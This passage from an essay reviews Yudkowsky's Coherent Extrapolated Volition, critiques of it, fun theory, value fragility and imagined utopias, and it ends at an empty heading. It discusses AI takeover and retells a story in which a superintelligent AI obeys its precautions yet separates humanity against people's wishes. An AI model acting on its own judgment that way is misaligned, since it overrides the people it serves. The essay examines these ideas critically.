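In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that any prediction covers a range of possible futures, and that the AI might find no single collective volition that holds across all of them.

Yudkowsky had allowed for the possibility that the AI would find that humanity wants nothing in the required sense, in which case it must not force an answer. A LessWrong wiki entry quotes him explaining that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of people's extrapolated wishes and hold other options open. It does not mean that those wishes must agree.

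Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present politics suggests, partly because some disputes rest on errors of fact that better knowledge would remove. He also thought that opposing hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. He supported this idea with an analogy to physics but gave no evidence, and two people who wish everyone well can still disagree completely about what is good for everyone.

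Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind later attacked the idea more broadly in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They described CEV as perhaps the most perfect expression of the belief that humanity has a hidden common goal, which an AI must help it discover. They think this belief reduces moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In their view, societies hold together despite real conflicts of value because they have laws, courts, legislatures and norms for handling them.

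In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) later rejected what they called the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same values. They argued that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They compared people who design AI around a shared truth to astronomers looking at something distant, and preferred the approach of a tailor who sews different pieces of cloth into a quilt. They also feared that putting a single vision into practice would become coercive, because people who did not fit it would be treated as less legitimate.

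Part of this criticism does not match what Yudkowsky wrote. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were somehow competent and cautious enough to build a Friendly AI. Because they fear their own mistakes, they ask what advice they would give an atheist doing the same job, and decide to follow it themselves. Leibo and colleagues retell this as the two sides discovering that they share one extrapolated volition. In the original, the two sides only recommend the same procedure, and each expects it to vindicate its own side. When they consider the most distant volitions, they "shrug helplessly". Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know whether cautious projects like these would have anything left to fight over. He also denied that CEV would have any moral authority. In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that careful versions of CEV treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

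Their objection is stronger when people's wishes conflict and somebody still has to decide. An AI that acts only where extrapolated wishes agree can leave many questions open, but a society has to settle the dispute when two groups claim the same land. It would still need courts and bargaining, and CEV would not supply them unless humanity's extrapolated wishes agreed on how they should work.

*Collective flourishing* also depends on values that may change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates choosing a target for AI from finding out what people want and from coping when the target changes. CEV addresses change by being able to replace itself, but it makes finding out what people want much harder, because those people do not exist yet.

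### A cruel majority

People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of humanity would care about kindness and fairness even after extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from harming themselves, but they might let anyone with a powerful computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them, or they might rewrite the procedure so that only they counted. He called this "a real possibility".

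Yudkowsky's Sysop of 2001 would have prevented the torture, but in 2004 he refused to write even that protection into the initial dynamic. The programmers would be deciding for everyone if they wrote a list of rights, and he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. He guessed that humanity would give CEV's successor a bill of rights. When another reader, Christian Rovner, said he was still uncomfortable that CEV could coerce people, Yudkowsky could offer only the Last Judge, or whatever other check the theory required.

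Another safeguard would be to give every person an AI that follows that person's own volition. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because he thought it could not be undone. Humanity acting together could decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals acting separately could not change the rules that governed them all. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a baby's own mind might turn the baby into something other than a human adult. Babies grow into human adults because of their genes and their parents' intentions, but a six-month-old's mind may not contain that goal.

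This is a good argument for starting with a choice that can be reversed, but a collective choice is not always reversible either. If the 80% removed the 20% from the procedure, the minority could never vote itself back in, and its only protection would be the Last Judge's refusal.

### The politics that CEV left out

Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. Its plan seemed to require it to build the first true AI, ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it succeeded, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who, he said, had received the same treatment after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

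He also asked what would happen if CEV failed, or if its output was a decision against creating a superintelligence. Nothing would prevent someone else from building one by another method. The institute's supporters could campaign to stop others, but he thought they would very likely lose, because voters would be benefiting enormously from increasingly intelligent systems.

In 2004 Yudkowsky had defended his lack of interest in politics by arguing that an AI built by terrorists and one built by well-meaning university researchers would have the same result, since neither group knew how to control what it built. The researchers were far more likely to get there first. That is a reason not to fight over whose values to put into an AI, but Hibbard was right that it still matters whether other people build one, since the off switch would stop only the institute's own machine.

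Hibbard was less fair in claiming that CEV assumed a final state of human history, since Yudkowsky expected the procedure to replace itself eventually. Hibbard preferred an AI that would keep interacting with people and learn to increase their long-term happiness, giving extra weight to unhappiness. He dismissed the warning about smiley faces, arguing that a superintelligent mind would surely be able to tell a human being from a drawing. But a mind that knows the difference can still make smiley faces if its training has given it that goal.

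### Fixed limits and silent help

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should aim at competence while always respecting factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of anyone's wishes, even idealised ones. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of a right action is what humanity would want. For instance, patients who are overconfident about a treatment may stick to it better. If an idealised humanity approved of such helpful deceptions, an AI following CEV would deceive people, which Kazeev and Phan's rules would forbid.

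Yudkowsky would presumably have asked what happens if the rules are wrong, as he asked about the Four Great Moral Principles. Kazeev and Phan answer that their limits are not just somebody's preferences. Evidence can show that a factual claim is false, and an auditor can compare a system's statements with its own probability estimates. Lawfulness is harder to defend this way. They define it as the predictable and equal application of rules, without endorsing every statute. They also want developers to publish the limits and let critics challenge them. That suits the AI systems of 2026, which their makers can retrain. A mistaken limit would be much more dangerous in the case that worried Yudkowsky, a superintelligence that nobody could correct.

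Yudkowsky did not want CEV to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he feared that they would consult it instead of developing their own philosophies. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also argues that AI should actively help people flourish, not just avoid harm. But it warns that this help becomes paternalism when a system steers people by values it keeps hidden, and it argues that users and communities should choose the goals the system pursues for them. Under CEV, people would get that choice only after the AI had acted on its prediction of what they would choose.

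## What did fun theory say makes a future worth living in?

From December 2008 to January 2009, four years after he announced a fee for speculating about the good future, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on fun theory. Fun theory is his account of what would keep life worth living once people had overcome scarcity, illness and death. His web page *Fun Theory* (2002) had already listed some of the questions, including whether eternal life would be boring and whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre is the highest form of existence.

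If a Friendly AI works as intended, nobody will be ill or poor, and machines will do every job better than people can, including engineering and research. It is not obvious what people would do all day. A common answer is that they would play games, and in *High Challenge* (2008) Yudkowsky considered where that answer leads. Games contain tasks that take effort, so somebody would write a program that takes over when a player gets stuck or bored, though it would be simpler to make the game easy in the first place. If players want only gold and points, the best game would give them these immediately, and technological progress would end with people staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

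Philosophers had made a similar complaint about very long lives. Bernard Williams distinguished conditional desires, such as wanting a good meal if one is going to be alive anyway, from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to be alive at all. He discussed a fictional woman who had lived so long that, in his view, she had no categorical desires left. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Fun Theory*, conservatives routinely treat endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending life. If they are right, a Friendly AI could still achieve the preventive aim, but the positive aim would lead to disappointment.

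### Challenges worth meeting

Yudkowsky's first piece of advice was to imagine an ordinary day for someone who has lived in a utopia for some time. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series for writers and futurists, he described a tired and hungry peasant who hears that in heaven nobody works and the streets are gold. The peasant would think this was wonderful news, but might not find heaven much fun two months later.

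He proposed replacing poor work with better work instead of abolishing work. He also thought that a long-term purpose should be good to pursue as well as good to achieve. He contrasted three-dimensional states with four-dimensional ones. A three-dimensional state is how the world is at one moment, for example whether anyone has cancer. A four-dimensional state includes how things unfold over time. He wanted people's lasting purposes to concern processes that continue, because someone whose only purpose was to end cancer would have no purpose left once it was gone.

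Yudkowsky thought the result sometimes matters more than the struggle. He thought a researcher who had spent twenty years happily looking for a cancer cure should take one if an alien superintelligence offered it for thirty dollars, because even one patient's suffering outweighs the fun of solving the problem.

Yudkowsky used a running race to explain what makes a challenge real. The other runners must be real, the result must be open, and the runner must win by effort instead of pressing a button. Somebody must also be conscious of running the race. A reader objected that memories are physical, so a full description of the present moment already includes whatever matters about the past. But two people could have identical memories of winning, even if one ran the race and the other got the memories from a machine. Their brains might be exactly alike, yet Yudkowsky would say that only the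 first had won anything. People who care only about how life feels from the inside will think the second has lost nothing, and much of the disagreement about fun theory is about whether anything beyond that feeling matters.

### Could people run out of new things to learn?

*Complex Novelty* (2008) begins with a passage from *Permutation City*, another novel by Greg Egan. A character named Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and is perfectly content, because software changes his interests at random intervals. He has already written more than three hundred comic operas, contributed to higher mathematics and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Yudkowsky found this "utterly horrifying". Peer learned nothing new from the last table leg, and Yudkowsky thought that a mind that changes so little was hardly experiencing time.

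Learning causes part of the problem. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second cube is less exciting because the solver already has those ideas. Cleverer people learn faster, so they should use up their fun sooner. Greater intelligence makes some problems too easy to be interesting, but it brings others within reach. Yudkowsky argued against becoming stupid to stay interested, since a chimpanzee cannot enjoy the cube at all.

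He called all the activities that are not boring "fun space" and argued that it grows as minds get larger. The number of problems that a mind of size N can represent grows as 2<sup>N</sup>. Only a few of these will be hard enough to be interesting and easy enough to solve, so he supposed that the number of enjoyable problems might grow only as N<sup>2</sup>. Doubling N from 10 to 20 would then multiply the representable problems by 1,024 and the enjoyable ones by four. He thought even this slower growth would provide more fun than anyone could use before moving on to a larger mind.

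The conclusion also depends on how quickly larger minds learn, and he gave no figure for this. Suppose each doubling makes a mind learn five times as fast. It would have four times as many enjoyable problems, so each stage would last four-fifths as long as the one before, and even an endless series of stages would last only five times as long as the first. If each doubling speeds up learning by less than four times, the stages get longer and the fun never runs out.

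Yudkowsky's other argument came from mathematics. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the Busy Beaver number for N is the largest number of steps that any such machine with N internal states can take before stopping. The first four numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2008 mathematicians believed the fifth to be 47,176,870. No single program can compute every Busy Beaver number. This suggested to him an endless sequence of insights that cannot be reduced to earlier ones. He called the argument inconclusive and conceded that a reader might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

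One commenter raised a harder problem. If people could copy an insight from one brain to another, learning it slowly would be a pretence, and the only real achievements would be discoveries that nobody had made before. There might not be enough of those for everyone. People could invent artificial puzzles, but the commenter could not see why solving the latest arbitrary mathematical problem would be better than carving the latest table leg. Yudkowsky's arguments are about how many insights exist, and they do not show how a large population could share the pleasure of finding them.

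Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) later took up the idea of fun space in *Artificial Fun* and discussed which parts of it different kinds of minds could reach.

### Strength, growth and other people

Yudkowsky wanted the inhabitants of a good future to seem more formidable than people today. Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, but modern people depend on tools that they could not make and often do not understand. Many stories about the future extend this trend until everyone is pressing buttons. The community summary *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength* describes his alternative, in which a society with power to spare could let people acquire new strengths of their own, even when specialising would be more efficient.

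He also thought each person's life should keep getting better, preferably in ways they could look forward to without knowing exactly what was coming. The events of a life should have lasting consequences, so a series of excellent video games would not make a life story.

Other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and sympathy makes dealing with them unlike operating a machine. Yudkowsky therefore advised against giving everyone an artificially perfect romantic partner, which would simplify life by reducing people's need for each other. He also worried about the size of modern society. Human ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person had a fair chance of being the best at something and could influence the group's decisions, but few people can be the best at anything among six billion.

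A superintelligence makes this last problem much worse, because people don't want to be minor characters in a world run by gods. He suggested either changing people so they wouldn't mind being unnecessary or keeping vastly superior minds "way off their playing field". He hoped that a powerful AI would not need to be conscious or meddlesome, and that stable rules, the same for everyone, could make most intervention unnecessary. These resemble the background rules he had imagined in 2004 for a Nice Place to Live. But people would still know that the AI could do whatever they were struggling to do.

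### A game with an easy way through

Yudkowsky explored that difficulty in *Harmful Options* (2008) with another computer game. Each level has a long, difficult route and, beside it, a corridor that the player can always see. The corridor bypasses every enemy, leads straight to the goal, and supplies all the items and experience points that the player would have earned on the difficult route.

Suppose the level takes ten hours to play, or one minute if the player takes the corridor. A player who refuses the corridor still plays the same ten hours, so the extra option does no harm to a perfectly rational player. But a human player who has just lost the same fight for the third time knows that it was unnecessary and that the next one will be too. Yudkowsky thought this would make the game less fun even for someone who never took the corridor.

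Readers gave examples from games. One found *Skyrim* more satisfying at high difficulty, but felt tempted to turn the difficulty down after every hard battle. Another complained that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can bypass almost every obstacle through the ventilation system. These are only anecdotes, but they support the claim that an unused shortcut can spoil a challenge for some people.

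An available shortcut does not always spoil a project. People still run marathons although cars exist, and they still play chess although programs beat every human player, because they want to do the running or playing themselves. The corridor is more damaging because it gives the player the same rewards. A good future might therefore contain a very capable AI without spoiling people's projects, provided they value doing the thing as well as having it done.

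Yudkowsky also cited research on choice finding that people tend to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains, so a diner who chooses one dessert from fourteen may dwell on the thirteen they gave up. A commenter later linked to work that found no significant harm from having more options. That finding weakens his general case against large menus but has little bearing on the game, where one tempting alternative causes the trouble.

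Closing the corridor would mean deciding for the player. Yudkowsky thought that adults are very rarely justified in removing choices from other adults who have not chosen to trust them, but added that this might be different for a mind that could reliably foresee people's mistakes. A commenter named Goetz found it "deeply creepy" to hear this from someone who planned to build an AI that would take over the world. Yudkowsky refused to answer, saying that Goetz regularly misrepresented him.

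In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in which more dangerous options would be harder to unlock. By the time someone could build a gun, for example, they should understand what happens when they fire it. In 2001 he had wanted an AI to help mostly by giving people what they asked for, but he now thought that even offering it could sometimes harm them.

### Why write about fun at all?

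Yudkowsky gave three reasons in a post of 2 January 2009, and the first was motivation. He argued that people will not work to create a future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. He saw building the future as a common project for people without religion, and expected the project to suffer if they could not feel enthusiastic about it. He added that nobody without hope signs up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in case they can later be revived.

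Yudkowsky took the complaint about bleak pictures from George Orwell, who had noticed that writers could not describe a perfect world that anyone wanted to live in. Orwell thought that the usual Christian heaven "would attract nobody". He found the noble horses in *Gulliver's Travels* dreary and, in a line quoted in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), wrote that they, like the inhabitants of other utopias, were "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". He also observed that the wish to avoid living in H. G. Wells's hygienic future had become a conscious political motive.

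*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a later post on the blog Cold Takes, offers some evidence of this reaction. Its author had polled people to test whether any utopia appealed broadly, but when people discussed the subject, much of the conversation turned to dystopia. One person associated the idea of utopia with totalitarianism.

The second reason was religious. Defenders of a good God sometimes argue that people need hardship to develop self-reliance and responsibility. Yudkowsky thought fun theory would let readers imagine a more pleasant world that developed those qualities better, and that next to it, losing both legs because another driver crashed into you would not look like part of a benevolent design.

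His third reason was to show how many conditions a worthwhile life depends on. People who expect any advanced mind to lead an interesting life often imagine removing a few human habits, such as enjoying peanut butter, while leaving curiosity and happiness in place. He wanted them to notice that curiosity and happiness are human traits too.

Readers disagreed about whether the pictures would help. One, Roko, thought that ordinary people would need specifics. It would sound mad to tell them that an AI would carry out their coherent extrapolated volition, but they might listen to talk of curing a grandfather's dementia or relieving stress at work. Another reader doubted that people who needed detailed predictions to stay motivated would do anything useful except donate money. A third had found the abstract prospect of making things as good as possible enough to give their life a focus. Some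 of Yudkowsky's most committed readers seem to have preferred to be motivated by the hope of a better world without a detailed picture of it.

### Why losing one value might ruin everything

*Value is Fragile* turns the list of good things into a warning. Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality shape it. He gave three examples of an AI that had received nearly all human values but lacked one:

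- An AI without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
- An AI that values feelings but not what they are about gives itself the sensation of making discoveries, finding love and helping friends, without doing any of these things.
- An AI that does not value conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky was not sure that this was possible.

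An AI with nine-tenths of our values could still create a worthless future, because the values may not simply add up. Suppose that each of ten values gets a score between 0 and 1, and that the future's worth is the product of the scores. Nine perfect scores and one zero then give zero. Yudkowsky offered no such formula, and he did not think that every value behaves this way, only that more than one does. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

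In 2000 he had expected a superintelligence to find its own way to a good future, so the main danger was failing to build one in time. Fun theory instead describes a good future as something with many parts, which an AI would be very unlikely to produce by accident. If fun theory is right, the more someone wants that future, the less willing they should be to run an AI whose goals they do not understand. They also cannot count on the machines to enjoy the universe after humans are gone.

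Critics replied that some of these values would arise anyway. A reader named Tim Tyler expected advanced evolved organisms to care about challenge and novelty. Another critic argued that boredom is useful to almost any mind with a goal. An AI that mines gold, for example, must explore to find more, so it will learn not to repeat itself.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this. He argued that an efficient gold miner would explore only as long as that helped it find more gold. If it had a million days, it might spend the first thousand trying different methods and the other 999,000 repeating the best one. Humans get bored even when repetition works best, which he saw as a quirk of evolution that most possible minds would not share. His answer is convincing for an AI with a fixed goal in a predictable world, but less so where rivals keep changing the conditions, because the AI would then have to keep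 exploring. One critic argued that Yudkowsky's reasoning applies fully only if a single AI takes over suddenly. In a slower transition with many competing minds, this critic thought, people should study and try to preserve the conditions that produce curiosity and affection.

### Human values or Yudkowsky's tastes?

Yudkowsky liked difficult games and said he played them trying to kill every monster and collect every experience point. A future of endless learning and ever-greater challenges would suit him well, but it might not suit other people.

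Some of his readers said it would not. One complained that he treated endless pleasure as horrifying, when they were horrified by the idea of spending eternity proving theorems that made life no easier. Another asked him to respect the simple pleasure of making things, and suggested carving at least four table legs to make a table. A third thought the society in *Brave New World* would be quite an improvement. *Local Ordinances of Fun* (Alicorn, 2012) used his thirty-one laws as a template for a reply, and its title implies that such rules hold only locally. A later critic said they would ask a friendly AI for a brain that did not get bored, and thought Yudkowsky failed to acknowledge that some people care about their inner experiences for their own sake.

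These readers chose to comment, so their comments don't show how common such views are, but they do show that thoughtful people disagree about the central claims. Yudkowsky's main objection to a life of passive bliss was that he would not want it. He admitted that human nature does not justify anything by itself, and appealed instead to what people wish they were. But someone who wishes to be passive and content could make the same appeal.

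How much this matters depends on what the theory is used for. As a design for everyone's future, it would impose Yudkowsky's preferences on people who do not share them, and he had already refused to write his guesses about a pleasant world into CEV's initial dynamic. As motivation, it works only for people who find the picture attractive. This matters least for the warning that values are fragile, because people can accept the warning without agreeing on a list of values. Even those who prefer bliss to challenge would get nothing from an AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips.

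### *Deep Utopia*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the problem in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which considers a world with technology advanced enough to alter people's feelings directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, boredom and meaninglessness need not be a problem there, since it would be trivial to adjust people's brains until everything seemed deeply meaningful. The worry is that they would feel happy and fulfilled with no objective reason to, which seems like cheating to many people. The reviewer thinks some of them will insist on a solution that does not cheat, and that the utopia will be incomplete until they are satisfied too.

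The example of Peer and his table legs had raised this worry in 2008, and Yudkowsky's answer was that the effort and the victory must both be real. But if a machine could do everything better, it is hard to say what real effort would be for. The philosopher Bernard Suits had proposed that people in a utopia would play games, accepting the difficulties for the sake of playing, and he urged people to start devising good games now. Yorke objected that nobody can know whether those games would be enough, because nobody can say what they would be like. The reviewer of *Deep Utopia* thinks a lot depends on what counts as cheating. A strict definition might rule out any challenge invented just to keep people busy, which would include most games.

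## Why were the imagined eutopias strange, frightening or left unfinished?

Yudkowsky wrote his first posts on fun theory shortly after an argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog and had accused him of trying to take over the world. On 15 December 2008 Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Not Taking Over the World" that avoiding this would take some effort. Anyone who built a superintelligence and could choose its goals would have almost unlimited power, and he asked how a person could use it without becoming a malevolent god. Refusing to use the power would also harm people, and an old argument usually credited to Epicurus holds that a god who could prevent evil and does not is malevolent.

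Hanson replied that he was glad somebody was planning for such power, even if it was unlikely. But he worried that too many people would overestimate its likelihood and neglect other important futures.

Yudkowsky called the next day's post "Visualizing Eutopia". A eutopia is a good place that could exist, whereas "utopia" often suggests one that is perfect or impossible. He found a eutopia hard to imagine but thought people should try. It is hard partly because whoever describes one is choosing for billions of other people. When he tried to write a story set in one, he felt something like revulsion at the self-indulgence of designing a world that would suit him but probably not others.

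### Benjamin Franklin in the present

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. He thought Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past shocks us too. A film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set cats on fire for fun. Yudkowsky concluded that a good future would shock us because it was better.

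History supports only part of this. It shows that people usually prefer the customs of their own time, and they probably would even if customs had changed at random. Franklin's disgust would therefore not prove that we had improved or got worse. Since even a better society could disgust him, a comfortable picture of the far future looks doubtful.

For his story, Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it, but he never deliberately made the world worse. For example, he abolished textbooks and made discussing science in public as rude as revealing the end of a film, although he had always valued science as knowledge that belongs to everyone.

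To his surprise, he liked the result better than any of his serious proposals. He had designed those to look "sober and safe and sane", with everything voluntary and every exit clearly marked. He began to wonder whether they would mainly comfort people who live in constant danger of death, and matter less to people who were no longer afraid.

He left the setting almost entirely unpublished. It attracted him so much that he had to work to resist it, and he thought it was probably unwise to picture one's ideal future in much detail. When a reader promised that everyone would be fine, he replied that he had to ask whether the setting would drive more than 5% of his audience insane. He may have been half joking, but one reader linked their own suicidal thoughts to fiction he had already published. Another said the fun theory posts had made them much happier, because they had assumed that everyone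 would die in an apocalypse.

### Weirdtopia

Yudkowsky turned his experiment into an exercise in his next post, *Building Weirdtopia*. He observed that a utopia and a dystopia both confirm the moral views their author started with. A libertarian who imagines a paradise of free trade and a hell of regulation learns nothing from either. He therefore added a third kind of world, the weirdtopia, which goes against its author's instincts but is arguably better than the utopia. His one complete example was the public understanding of science:

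- In the utopia, everyone over the age of nine understands evolution and Newton's physics, and people treat great scientists like rock stars.
- In the dystopia, people think science is boring and possibly treasonous, and the law bans stem cell research.
- In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises. They study it in private groups with fearsome initiation rituals. A stranger may know only very basic science, but will have done revolutionary work in it.

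A reader had worried that fun theory may not leave enough original discoveries for everyone, and the weirdtopia would help with this. If nobody gives away the answers, millions of people can each discover gravity. But secrecy would be terrible for anyone who needed a medicine someone else had already discovered. One reader suggested treating textbooks like video game guides, which players open only when they are stuck. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if somebody had such a guide to the rest of their life. The answer was to use it to get out of present difficulties and then lock it in a bank, though it might be worth looking up the cure for cancer first. Secret science therefore seems defensible only once nobody's life depends on sharing it.

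Yudkowsky also wrote a utopia and a dystopia for each of economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, and left the five weirdtopias blank for readers to fill in. His dystopias for the mind include one in which a badly designed AI has killed everyone and another in which the government has "banned everything again" and people still get Alzheimer's disease. He presented these lists as the views he held before the exercise, so they reflect his instincts more than his conclusions. He evidently considered a ban a bad outcome, though he does not say in the list how bad he thought it was compared with extinction.

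One reader proposed choosing a president at random each year without telling the person. Officials would follow the president, note any remark that sounded like a decree, and carry it out after the year ended. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's sexual utopia, where nobody is jealous and sex in public is unremarkable, was already a weirdtopia. Imagining a weirdtopia can expose an author's assumptions, but people with different assumptions will imagine different ones.

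### Happiness that people refuse

Yudkowsky published a story about a future that goes wrong, "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009). A married man called Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with a young body and a missing fingertip restored. A wrinkled figure tells him that it is an AI, and that its maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions. It must not lie, arrange people's lives from outside or tamper with their minds. It then became a superintelligence in about three hours.

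The AI has ended ageing and made lethal violence impossible. It has also calculated that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it does not want to do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal new partners for both. Stephen will not see his wife or daughter for decades, but the AI expects everyone to be considerably happier in about a week.

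Yudkowsky used the story to show how an AI can get almost everything right and still do something that people would never have chosen. The AI knows how humans would have wanted their programmer to design it, but nothing in its goals makes it care. As one of the precautions, it will die when 90% of humanity has asked it to, and about 89.8% already have. This off switch works, but it doesn't undo anything the AI has done.

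The story shows how a long list of sensible rules can leave out something vital, though it cannot show how likely such a failure is. It was less successful in convincing readers that the result was bad. Many commenters thought the new world was good enough or even an amazing improvement, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make it before people stopped defending it. He suspected them of being contrary, but they may have been comparing it with the present, when everyone ages and dies, while he was comparing it with what the AI could have done. Another reader complained that Stephen never thinks of any female colleagues or friends, which makes women seem to matter only as romantic partners. The separation would be harder to defend if the story said more about those other relationships.

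In "Three Worlds Collide", a longer story from 2009, humans meet two alien species. One eats most of its own children, who are conscious, and considers this a virtue. The other has abolished its own suffering and finds human pain as intolerable as the humans find the eating of children. It proposes to change all three species, including by removing pain from human life. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the one he called the true ending, members of the human crew destroy a star to stop the aliens from reaching the rest of humanity, and billions of people die.

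The story's best argument is the parallel between the species. If humans may stop the first species for the sake of its children, the happier species can claim the same right to stop human parents from letting their children suffer. The humans can consistently reply that they value more than the absence of pain, and that altering their minds against their will would destroy some of what they value. But the consistency of their objection does not show that it is worth billions of lives. A reader who thinks ordinary suffering has little value could side with the happier species.

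### The humans in the Culture

The best-known fictional utopia among technologists is probably the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) mentions Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as declared admirers of Banks. The Culture's citizens are rich, healthy and beautiful, and generally live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities.

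In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complained mainly that the Culture's Minds leave the humans with nothing important to do. The Culture justifies its easy life by helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do this better and faster alone. He compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while four children come "along for the ride". He asked whether people would want such minds nearby if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them, though he did not object to minds greater than his own existing somewhere.

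He would have preferred existing humans to become more intelligent at a pace that was good for them, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. The first superintelligence should, if possible, not be conscious, because creating a new kind of conscious mind cannot be undone. He promised not to create a conscious superintelligence on his own authority, since it might decide that humanity's turn was over.

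One reader objected that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from people who want power. Another pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. This reader thought that slowing that person down to spare other people's feelings was an odd moral rule.

The reader who thought that humans need the Minds' protection also argued that trade would keep humans useful, because a less productive country can still gain by trading with a more productive one. Another reader replied that trade would not protect humans' role if the resources that support a human could support a second Mind instead. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If the numbers of Minds and humans are fixed, it helps to have the human make widgets. But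 if a second Mind could replace the human, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while one Mind and one human could make only about half as much.

Yudkowsky thought that people have only their own preferences to build a future from, so he asked readers whether they preferred that humans keep the main role, and did not claim to have proved that they should. His argument is therefore strong for people who want their efforts to decide the course of history, but weaker for anyone who already leaves history to others and cares mostly about family and friends.

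### Trying to make a utopia attractive

Bostrom (2008), in *Letter from Utopia*, tried to make readers long for the future rather than shock them as Yudkowsky did. The letter's narrator is one of the reader's possible future selves, who begins by asking the reader to remember their best moment and describes it as no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the Sun. The narrator says that reaching utopia would require defeating ageing and other causes of death, expanding the mind, and increasing well-being.

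Bostrom's letter contains no blueprint or timetable. It doesn't present utopia as a place or a form of society, so there are no customs for anyone to dislike. The change would be profound but could be gradual, like a baby growing into an adult. Bostrom warns that the pursuit of utopia may bring out the worst in people, and that anyone who tries to remove suffering should take care, because every emotion has a function. Yet the letter's future self also feels guilty that people could have created utopia sooner, which makes waiting seem harmful too.

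In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tested whether specific descriptions of utopia could appeal widely. He collected the most appealing ones he could find, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people online to rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The most popular description emphasised freedom. In it, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with others, and everyone could afford to. A version that left out wealth, happiness and fulfilment still came third. This surprised Karnofsky because most respondents were on the political left. His utopia centred on government did very badly.

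Karnofsky thought that detailed utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many different ways of life, and alien because they are so far from what people know. An abstract utopia of free choice avoids these problems but is hard to picture. He gave Bostrom's letter as an example of the abstract kind.

People agreed much more about single improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia* (2021), Karnofsky reported average scores of at least 4.5 for a world where nobody goes hungry, one without violent conflict, and one without discrimination by race or gender. Respondents could presumably imagine each improvement while keeping whatever they liked about their present lives. The survey measured people's reactions to short descriptions, so it doesn't show how much they would enjoy living in these worlds.

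Karnofsky then arranged possible utopias from the most conservative, the present world without cancer, to the most radical, constant pleasure for everyone. In between, people might spend fifty simulated years living through a love affair and a divorce, hear one perfectly timed piece of music at the end, and call the whole experience a song. His favourite was a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different world. People could choose a door, return later and choose again, and anyone could design a new world to add to the choices.

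The waiting room lets people disagree about the good life, but it would still need rules that apply behind every door. Someone could design a world in order to mistreat the people in it, the problem that led Yudkowsky to the Sysop in 2001. Karnofsky also allowed people to forget the waiting room and find themselves back there after ten years. Someone who did this and was miserable could not leave early, because they would not know there was anywhere else to go. Even with so much choice, people may disagree about the result. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommended a story by Alicorn that he expected some readers to consider a utopia and others a dystopia.

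### Telling a good future from a bad one

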